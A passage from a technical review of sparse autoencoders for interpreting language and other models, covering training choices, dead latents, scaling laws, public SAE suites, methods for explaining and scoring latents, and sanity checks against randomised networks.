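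However, reconstruction errors in the residual stream can do more damage. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs at all three sites in Google's Gemma 3 models. The share of variance left unexplained was about the same at each site, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently raised the language model's loss more than the others. This is probably because a reconstructed residual stream replaces everything later layers can read at that position, whereas a reconstructed MLP output replaces only one contribution to the stream.

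He et al. got a different ranking on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, where SAEs on the attention output hurt the model's predictions most. They suggest that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors in them matter more, but that should also be true of Gemma. The two groups also took the attention vectors at different points, before attention's final matrix multiplication in Gemma and after it in Qwen, and used different texts and sparsity levels, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for the result. In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, the MLP-output SAEs explained notably less of the variance than those at the other two sites, yet MLP-output SAEs generally hurt the model's predictions less than attention SAEs did. Anyone choosing a site by reconstruction quality should therefore measure the loss as well.

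### Choosing the depth

Early layers tend to yield features of single tokens and short local patterns, while middle layers yield more abstract ones. Features in late layers are often about which token to output next. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude because they expected abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they hoped that layer would be rich in features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

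He et al. searched only the first 80% of the layers for a feature that makes a model refuse requests, because a direction found later might just suppress the words of a refusal. They chose layer 18 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. In a one-layer transformer, the single MLP is also the last one before the output, so every feature both responds to the input and affects the output. For example, Bricken et al. found a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and also makes further base64 more likely.

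Reconstruction quality also varies with depth, but not steadily. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP output preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in roughly layers 2 to 4, and then improved gradually up to layer 27, the last. He et al. suggest that features mix strongly in layers 2 to 4 as the model moves from local patterns to more stable representations. This explanation is a guess, but the dip appears at both sites, so it is less likely to be an accident of one of them. The first two layers are easy to reconstruct partly because they contain simple features, so the easiest layers to reconstruct are not necessarily the most interesting.

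Groups with enough resources now train on every layer instead of choosing one. McDougall and colleagues did this, but used their widest range of settings only at four depths, 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model.

### Collecting and normalising the activations

Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million stretches of text from the Pile, a large public collection, through their transformer. They saved the activation vectors for 250 tokens from each, which made 10 billion vectors, and shuffled them. Without shuffling, a training batch of 8,192 vectors would come from only about 33 texts, and because neighbouring tokens share a topic and a style, each update would pull the SAE towards whatever those texts were about. Although the model was tiny, 10 billion vectors with 512 entries each take up about 10 terabytes at two bytes per number.

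An SAE needs this much data because most features are rare. The latents in these SAEs were typically active on between one in a thousand and one in a million tokens. A latent at the rare end would be active on only about 8,000 of 8 billion vectors. The group found that more data made features "sharper" and easier to interpret, and that it was best not to repeat vectors during training.

Researchers usually rescale the vectors before training, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If the vectors at one layer are ten times as long as at another, the squared reconstruction error is 100 times as large, but the number of active latents is the same. With an L0 penalty, the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ would then have to be 100 times as large to keep the same balance between the two. McDougall and colleagues divide all vectors from a site by one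 fixed number, so that their mean squared length is 1, and can then use similar settings everywhere. After training, they build the scale back into the SAE's weights so that users can feed it raw activations.

A few vectors remain extreme even after rescaling. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs by the Qwen team at Alibaba, excludes very long vectors, which occur most often at the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. If such a vector is 100 times as long as a normal one, the same percentage error in reconstructing it adds 10,000 times as much to the loss, so a handful of them could dominate training.

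Training SAEs on a chat model also requires choosing what text to use. McDougall et al. took SAEs already trained on the base version of each Gemma model and continued training them on conversations made up of real users' prompts and the chat version's answers. This takes less compute than training from scratch, and earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most latents carry over. He et al. trained SAEs directly on the chat versions of Qwen3, but used text from educational web pages.

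### Setting the width and running the training

Researchers often give the width as a multiple of the number of dimensions, called the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 for most models and up to 64 for its mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP weights. A wider dictionary has room for rarer features, but the memory and compute it needs grow in proportion to its width.

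These costs add up quickly. For Qwen3-8B, each layer has 4,096 dimensions and each SAE has 65,536 latents. The encoder and decoder matrices together then contain

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \approx 537 \text{ million}$$

weights. One SAE for each of the 36 layers makes about 19 billion, more than twice as many as in the language model itself.

McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0 values and wider dictionaries both improved reconstruction on the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, with little effect on the latents' automated interpretability scores. But on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with about 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000 at the same L0, and at layer 2 the wider SAEs also explained unusually little variance.

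Training an SAE resembles training any small network. In *Gemma Scope 2*, each decoder direction starts as a random vector of length one, and the encoder starts as a copy of the decoder. For each batch of 4,096 vectors, the SAE computes its reconstructions and the optimiser adjusts the weights. The code then resets every decoder direction to length one. The sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength over the first 50,000 steps, presumably because a strong penalty at the start would switch latents off before they became useful.

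McDougall and colleagues also added a penalty on latents that are active too often, the side effect of JumpReLU training mentioned above. An aggressive version removed every latent that was active on more than 10% of tokens. For a few SAEs, they added a short final phase that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. This pushes the dictionary towards features that affect the output rather than those that only account for a lot of variance.

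### Dead latents

Some latents stop activating during training and never recover. A ReLU that outputs zero on every input passes back no gradient, so the optimiser has no information about how to improve that latent's encoder weights. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
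| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about 4.3 times as many live ones, so much of the extra compute was wasted on dead latents.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents using inputs that the SAE handled badly. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of the loss. The latent's decoder direction was set to that input, scaled to length one. Its encoder weights pointed the same way but were only a fifth as long as the average live latent's, so that the restarted latent would fire weakly at first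 and not disturb the others. This worked better than restarting with random weights, although the loss still jumped each time.

Counting only dead latents can make an SAE look better than it is. Many latents in these dictionaries weren't dead but fired on only about one token in ten million, and Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of them. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on a similar model, found no dead latents, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rarely firing latents had the same encoder direction, and he couldn't work out what it meant. Bricken and colleagues think such latents are by-products of SAE training.

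Gao and colleagues replaced restarts with an extra loss term. After the SAE has reconstructed a vector, some error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is left over. The method takes the dead latents with the highest pre-activations and uses them to produce an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of this error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert \mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}} \rVert_2^2$$

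The dead latents get a gradient again, which pushes them towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. This term, together with starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder, kept dead latents to 7% in the SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same term with the same weight and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all its SAEs.

### Scaling laws

A large SAE is too expensive to train several times, so researchers use smaller runs to predict the best settings. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that the compute $C$ for one SAE is proportional to its width $M$ times the number of training steps $T$. They trained many SAEs with different values of both and found that the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute fell roughly as a power law. The best width and the best number of steps followed power laws too:

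$$M_{\text{best}} \propto C^{p}, \qquad T_{\text{best}} \propto C^{q}$$

Because $C$ is proportional to $M \times T$, the exponents must add up to about 1. If both were one half, 100 times the compute would allow ten times the width and ten times the steps. The group found that the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps, at least over the range they tested. They used this trend to choose how long to train the dictionary with 34 million latents.

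Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held fixed, reconstruction error fell as a power law in the total number of latents. They also trained SAEs on a series of models built like GPT-4 but smaller, and found that larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error. This makes the method harder to apply to frontier models, because the compute required rises with both the size of each activation vector and the number of latents.

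Both sets of laws predict training loss, which is only a proxy for what researchers want. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead latents, but only with a sensible sparsity coefficient, and they had little confidence that theirs was the best. Their careful scaling analysis did not prevent dead latents, which made up about two-thirds of the dictionary from their longest run.

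### From one small layer to GPT-4

The first runs on language models were small. In September 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, applied the method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open models from the research group EleutherAI. The main experiments used the residual stream. Replacing the activations at layer 2 of the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised its perplexity from 25 to 40, meaning the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

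Bricken and colleagues published their study of the one-layer transformer a month later. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors, far more than Cunningham's group had used. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the loss increase caused by removing the MLP. The widest, trained with the same sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. They warned that these percentages probably overstate how well the SAE performs, because in informal tests a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP scored about as well.

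At the time nobody knew whether the method would work on a production model. By May 2024 Templeton and colleagues had trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. In June Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. The method scaled in the sense that training remained stable and produced features people could recognise. However, the tenfold loss of effective compute on GPT-4, described above, shows that the reconstruction lost a large part of the model's ability.

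Both groups had studied one layer of a model that outsiders couldn't inspect. *Gemma Scope*, which Google DeepMind released in August 2024, instead covered every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and selected layers of the 27B version. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to a million, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. It took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Each site has SAEs at several sparsity levels, and the recommended "canonical" ones have an average L0 close to 100, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

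### Public suites since 2025

Since then, the largest public releases have been suites of this kind, which let other researchers study SAEs without paying to train them.

| Suite | Models | Layers covered | Sites | Widths | L0 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B | All (18 to 62 per model) | Residual stream, MLP output, attention output | 16K and 256K; up to 1M on the residual stream at four depths | 10 to 150 |
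| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All (24 to 64 per model) | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | All for 1.7B and 4B; first nine for 8B | All three for 1.7B and 4B; residual stream for 8B | 16K and 65K | 80 or 160 |

*Gemma Scope 2* has the widest range of settings, and every SAE comes in versions for the base and chat models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced it in December and highlighted its use of Matryoshka training, the nested-dictionary method mentioned earlier. The release also includes dictionaries that span several layers.

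*Qwen-Scope* has 544 SAEs, two for each of 272 layers. They cover the base versions of six models and the chat version of a seventh, Qwen3.5-27B. He and colleagues present their own suite as a complement because theirs covers chat models and more sites. They trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens per model using 14 GPUs, which is modest for a company like Alibaba. When their paper appeared in June 2026, they planned to release the SAEs in the following months.

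Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists many smaller releases. As of 2026, these include SAEs by the researcher David Chanin for Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and others for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes* describes Matryoshka SAEs that a team trained with compute left over at the end of a research fellowship. They cover the residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. The team did not tune the settings aggressively and describes the results as "hopefully" decent.

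These suites do not cover the models that companies now consider their best. Training SAEs requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders can only train them on open-weight models, and nobody has published SAEs for every layer of the largest ones.

### Vision, proteins and DNA

Nothing in the SAE's loss is specific to text, so the method should work on any network that produces activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues found an early hint of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their SAEs only on text, but several latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to images of the same subjects.

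In 2024 Liv Gorton applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues had found neurons that detect curves at particular angles. Some of the angles in between had no neuron, and the SAEs found curve detectors for some of these. Gorton checked the new detectors by comparing how strongly each one responded to curves at different angles. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to describe.

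Biology provides a better test in one respect, because databases already record what many sequences do. Elana Simon and James Zou trained an SAE with 10,240 latents on each layer of a small version of ESM-2, a model that learns to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They then compared the latents' activations with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database maintained by experts. In the best layer, 2,548 latents closely matched a known concept, such as a binding site or a structural motif. At most 46 individual neurons did so in any layer. Because a layer has only 320 neurons, the difference is smaller as a share, at about 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons. The latents also covered more concepts, with up to 143 against 15 for the neurons.

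Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, predicts the next letter in DNA sequences. With the interpretability company Goodfire, the team trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter version. They searched for latents whose activations matched annotated regions of genomes. They found some for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others for structures in the resulting proteins. One latent fired on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. In *E. coli* its activations matched the annotated prophages, and it also fired on the short fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune system. The latents for gene structure also identified the coding parts of a gene in the woolly mammoth genome.

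## Working out what a feature means

Training gives each latent an encoder row, a decoder direction and an index, but no name. Researchers named latent 31,164,353 in the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" only after reading the text that activates it and testing their guess. A name like this can mean three things, each of which needs a different test: that the latent fires only when the concept is present, that it fires whenever the concept is present, or that it pushes the model's output towards the concept.

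Templeton and colleagues call the first two properties specificity and sensitivity:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

A latent's specificity and sensitivity are what statisticians call precision and recall. Suppose a text has 5,000 tokens about a particular bridge, and a latent is active on 1,000 tokens, 950 of which are about that bridge. Its specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is only 19%, so it would make a poor bridge detector. Neither number measures the latent's effect on the output, and in principle a latent could respond reliably to something without having any function in the model.

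### Reading the activations

Researchers usually begin by running the model on a large amount of text and reading the passages where the latent is most active. For latent 31,164,353, nearly all of these mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

The passages that activate a latent most strongly can mislead because they are a small, extreme sample. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 10,000 times in a billion tokens, so the top 20 passages cover 0.2% of its activations. Someone who read only the top 20 for the Golden Gate Bridge latent would not learn that it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The examples also depend on the choice of text. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from public datasets that contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, so the examples may not show clearly what a latent responds to in a chat.

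A better approach is to also read examples where the feature activates more weakly. Templeton and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into equal bands and picked random examples from each. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues, reports that explanations based on the whole range scored significantly better than those based on the top examples alone. The test used an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. Adding more examples helped only up to a point.

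Nobody can read examples for millions of latents, so a language model usually writes the explanations. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used this approach for all 36,864 latents of an SAE on SmolLM2, a small open model. For each latent, they collected the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly, marked the activating token with double angle brackets, and asked GPT-5 mini for a short description that was "concise but not too vague".

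The published explanations show what can go wrong. One describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", apparently because GPT-5 mini mistook the prompt's own markers for part of the pattern. Another groups file extensions, the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal" as short identifier-like tokens. That latent may be polysemantic, or GPT-5 mini may have missed what the contexts had in common. At least five other latents have almost the same explanation, about small symbols that mark menus and lists, though they may differ in ways that 16 contexts do not reveal.

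### Scoring an explanation

A good explanation should let someone predict when the latent will fire on new text. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a test for neurons, and Bricken and colleagues then applied the test to SAEs. Using only the explanation, a language model guesses the activation on every token of an unseen passage. The explanation scores high if the guesses rise and fall with the true values.

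Two simpler tests, detection and fuzzing, are now common, and *Group-SAE* (2024) uses both. In detection, a judge model reads the explanation and decides which whole passages activate the latent. Fuzzing tests the explanation on individual tokens. In the version used in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the highlighting is correct. Half of the passages have the correct tokens highlighted, a quarter activate the latent but have the wrong tokens highlighted, and a quarter do not activate it.

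The scores depend heavily on the test passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, runs detection on 14 passages per latent. Two have the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample that favours stronger activations, and ten are random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that ignored the explanation and always answered "no" would be right on 10 of the 14, or 71%, so an accuracy of 80% would be only about 9 percentage points better.

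Detection penalises poor specificity, because if a latent also fires on things outside its explanation, the judge will fail to predict some of the activating passages. But the test has to include weak activations, where specificity is usually lowest, and *Kronecker Factorization* takes its activating passages only from the upper half of the activation range.

Sensitivity hardly affects the score. If a concept appears in one passage out of 10,000, a set of ten random passages will contain it in only about one test out of 1,000. A latent could therefore fail to activate on half of all mentions of its concept and still score almost as well.

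Vague explanations can also score well. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* describes a latent that fires on phrases like "said in a statement" and "said in an email". The language model explained it as "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". Few people could guess the pattern from that explanation, yet the explanation scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

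One remedy is to make the non-activating passages harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 passages in which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does. If the explanation is "bridges" but the latent responds only to one bridge, passages about other bridges should reveal the mistake. The study also draws its test passages from separate articles and has two language models, one from Alibaba and one from Mistral, test each other's explanations, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from its own habits of phrasing.

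*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems that other researchers have reported. Some explanations are too broad or do not match the latent's meaning, some fit many latents equally well, and some leave out the latent's effect on the output. Giving the explaining model more context does not always help and can make explanations vaguer. A good average score does not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features, because SAEs trained on randomised networks can also score well.

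### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues tested this latent more thoroughly than most. They found latents mainly by entering a short prompt and listing the latents that were most active on one of its tokens. Latent 31,164,353 was the most active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases with "Golden Gate", to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A single word activates several latents with closely related meanings, which makes it easy to give one of them a name that is too broad.

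They found the same latent by using a photograph of the bridge. Many latents fire on almost any image, so they excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge latent then ranked first, ahead of latents for places and phone numbers in San Francisco.

To measure specificity, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 of the latent's activations on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the whole passage) to 3 (it cleanly matches the highlighted text). Strong activations scored high and weak ones lower. The group offers several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, or the latent might respond partly to related ideas. Overlap between directions could also add noise. The ratings don't show which of these explanations is correct. The group chose this latent and three others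 because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the result is weak evidence about a typical latent.

Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, which is difficult to produce. A latent may also seem to miss cases because its name is broader than the true feature, or because a more specific latent activates on some of those cases instead, a problem called feature absorption.

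As a basic check, the group used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents in each language. This is good evidence that it responds to more than the English name. But these sentences refer to the bridge about as clearly as any text could, so the check does not measure how often the latent misses passing or indirect mentions. The images have the same limitation because the researchers picked them by hand.

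To test the effect on the output, the group set the latent's activation to a fixed value $c$, which they call clamping. They changed this one value in the SAE's reconstruction and kept the reconstruction error as it was, so that nothing else in the activation vector changed:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They did this at every token and ran the later layers on the modified vector. When they set $c$ to ten times the feature's highest activation in the training data, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

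The effect is striking and matches the name, which the group had chosen without looking at the output. However, the latent never reaches this strength on ordinary text. The group usually had to go beyond the normal range to get interesting results, and they suspect this is because they changed only one latent, whereas related latents normally fire together. Values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense, such as one endlessly repeated token. Clamping therefore shows what the direction can do at far above its usual strength, and is weaker evidence of what the latent does on ordinary text. A few chosen examples also cannot show how steering compares with simpler methods, which later benchmarks have tested.

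### Testing a guess step by step

In the same study, a series of small experiments corrected the initial interpretation of another latent. It fired on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt", which suggested that it detected mistakes in Python. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It did fire on code that divided by zero or passed an invalid input to a function, so it was not limited to typos. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

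They then tested how the latent affected the output. When they clamped it to three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for code that had no bug. When they clamped it to a large negative value, Claude predicted the result that faulty code would have given without the bug. Evidence from both inputs and outputs now supported the name, but gathering it took a person many carefully chosen inputs.

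Agent-based explainers are meant to automate this work. One of them is SAGE, which Jiaojiao Han and colleagues presented in 2026. As Meng and colleagues describe it, SAGE repeatedly proposes an explanation, tests it against the latent's activations and refines it. This should help with explanations like "mistakes in Python", which fit the first examples but fail on later ones. But it will not reveal the latent's effect on the output if it tests explanations only against activations.

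### Reading a latent's effect from its weights

A latent's activation strength is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the incomplete sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and ablated (switched off) each active latent in turn. They measured how much this reduced the probability of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Yet the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent the 97th. Across this prompt and one other, the correlation between activation strength and the effect of ablation was about 0.12. The group calls the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a list of the most active latents can omit important ones.

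Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, skip the activating text and look at the weights. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that has one row per token in its vocabulary and turns the final activation vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Multiplying this matrix by a latent's decoder direction estimates which tokens the latent makes more likely:

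$$\mathbf{s}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. For one latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the ten highest-scoring tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". A similar calculation estimates which tokens activate the latent by comparing its encoder weights with the vectors that represent incoming tokens.

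Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B are semantic, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rises from near zero in the first layer to over 50% in the last. The exact shares depend on the thresholds, each of which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer. The variation between layers is more reliable, because it changed little when they moved the thresholds. A language model that classified the token lists without access to these labels mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

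One experiment tested whether the weights predict a real effect by ablating 100 semantic latents per tested layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It ablated each latent on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the latent's top token. For comparison, it also ablated a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

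This is evidence about the output, which detection scores can't provide. The outcome isn't very surprising, though, because a direction that points towards a token's row in $W_U$ should raise that token's score unless later layers cancel it. The test also used only each latent's strongest example, so the effect at ordinary strengths may be much smaller. It checks only the decoder side, since ablation can't confirm which words activate the latent.

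Some latents may have a function with no natural description in words. Attention compares a "query" from one token with the "keys" of earlier tokens, and takes information mainly from the tokens whose keys match best. Liu and Deng used the weights of the next attention layer to find latents that strongly affect a token's query or key. Ablating a latent that affects queries changed the attention pattern by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating a comparable latent, depending on the layer and model. For latents that affect keys, the ratio was 9 to 37. An accurate explanation of the text that activates such a latent could still miss its effect on attention.

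### Translating decoder directions into words

SAEVerbalizer, the method of Meng and colleagues, also works without activating text, but it produces an explanation in words. They add a latent's decoder direction to the activation vectors of a language model while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original vector, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the decoder direction scaled to length one, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the vectors at that point. The coefficient $\alpha$, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The model then writes a short explanation. An untrained model is almost useless at this, so the group trained the layers after the insertion point on latents that already had explanations on Neuronpedia. They first used a language model to filter out explanations that were unclear or poorly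 supported.

A judge model then compared the new explanations with Neuronpedia's for latents that were not in the training set. The best results came from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B:

| Training examples | Latents that met the training standard | Latents that met a stricter standard | Early latents that met the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
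| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The early latents have low numbers in the dictionary, and the Matryoshka training of *Gemma Scope 2* gives them priority. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, and never exceeded 11% at layer 22 of Gemma 3 1B. But the 27B version also worked on a narrower dictionary for the same layer without further training, with agreement between 56% and 66%. This suggests that it had learned something about directions at that layer, not just the contents of one dictionary.

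The method can also combine directions. Adding half of a latent for love and enthusiasm to half of a latent for coffee produced the explanation "love of coffee". A related method, SAEExplainer, also inserts representations into a model, but trains that model by rewarding preferred explanations. Meng and colleagues did not compare the two methods, because the SAEExplainer group had not released its trained models and data.

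These percentages measure agreement with Neuronpedia, whose explanations come from the strongest activating examples and may be wrong themselves. The test includes only latents with clear explanations, so it doesn't show how the method performs on confusing ones. For one latent, Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". SAEVerbalizer's was better, because the latent's strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever". Measuring agreement can't detect that kind of improvement, and the group did not systematically test whether its explanations predict activations or effects on the output.

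## Comparison with neurons, random directions and untrained networks

An SAE takes a lot of compute to train and only approximates the layer it describes, but it is still worth training if it reveals something that methods needing less compute miss. Good reconstruction and high-scoring explanations can't establish this on their own, because a much simpler method might score just as well.

### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

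A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so an SAE trained on it has no learned features to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test the usual SAE scores. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version they replaced every weight, including the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. They also used copies of the models saved before training began.

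One control used the trained model but replaced each token's input vector with new random noise every time the token appeared. SAEs trained on this model's activations should therefore have had no consistent features to find.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model generated explanations for 100 latents from each SAE and then performed the fuzzing test described earlier. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also much more similar between the trained and randomised models than between either and the control. Loss recovered was uninformative because a randomised model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

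The overlap is weaker in small models. On Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words and concepts are already rare and separate in the input, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

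The latents themselves did differ. For each latent, the group took the passages that activated it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on the word "forever" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise. Their SAEs had mostly found latents that fire on only one or a few tokens, and such latents are very easy to explain.

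This makes sense because, with fixed embeddings, the same token always enters the transformer as the same vector. The residual stream carries that vector forward even if the layers add only noise, so an SAE can find it at any depth. Heap and colleagues also consider whether random layers make the activations sparser, but they do not determine the mechanism.

One can therefore defend the SAEs on the grounds that they correctly described networks that do little more than pass tokens along. But a high average score at a deep layer could still come from latents for irony and legal reasoning or from latents for individual words, and the reader can't tell which. Entropy helps only a little in telling them apart, because the noise control also had high entropy, though nothing about it was abstract. A more useful report would give the score for a randomised copy of the same model alongside the score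 for the real one.

### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation vector was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This can't happen by chance, since the best match among 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about a third.

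When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance, roughly as much as the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3. TopK found 99.9% of the features, which the group attributes to TopK's stricter limit on the number of active latents per vector.

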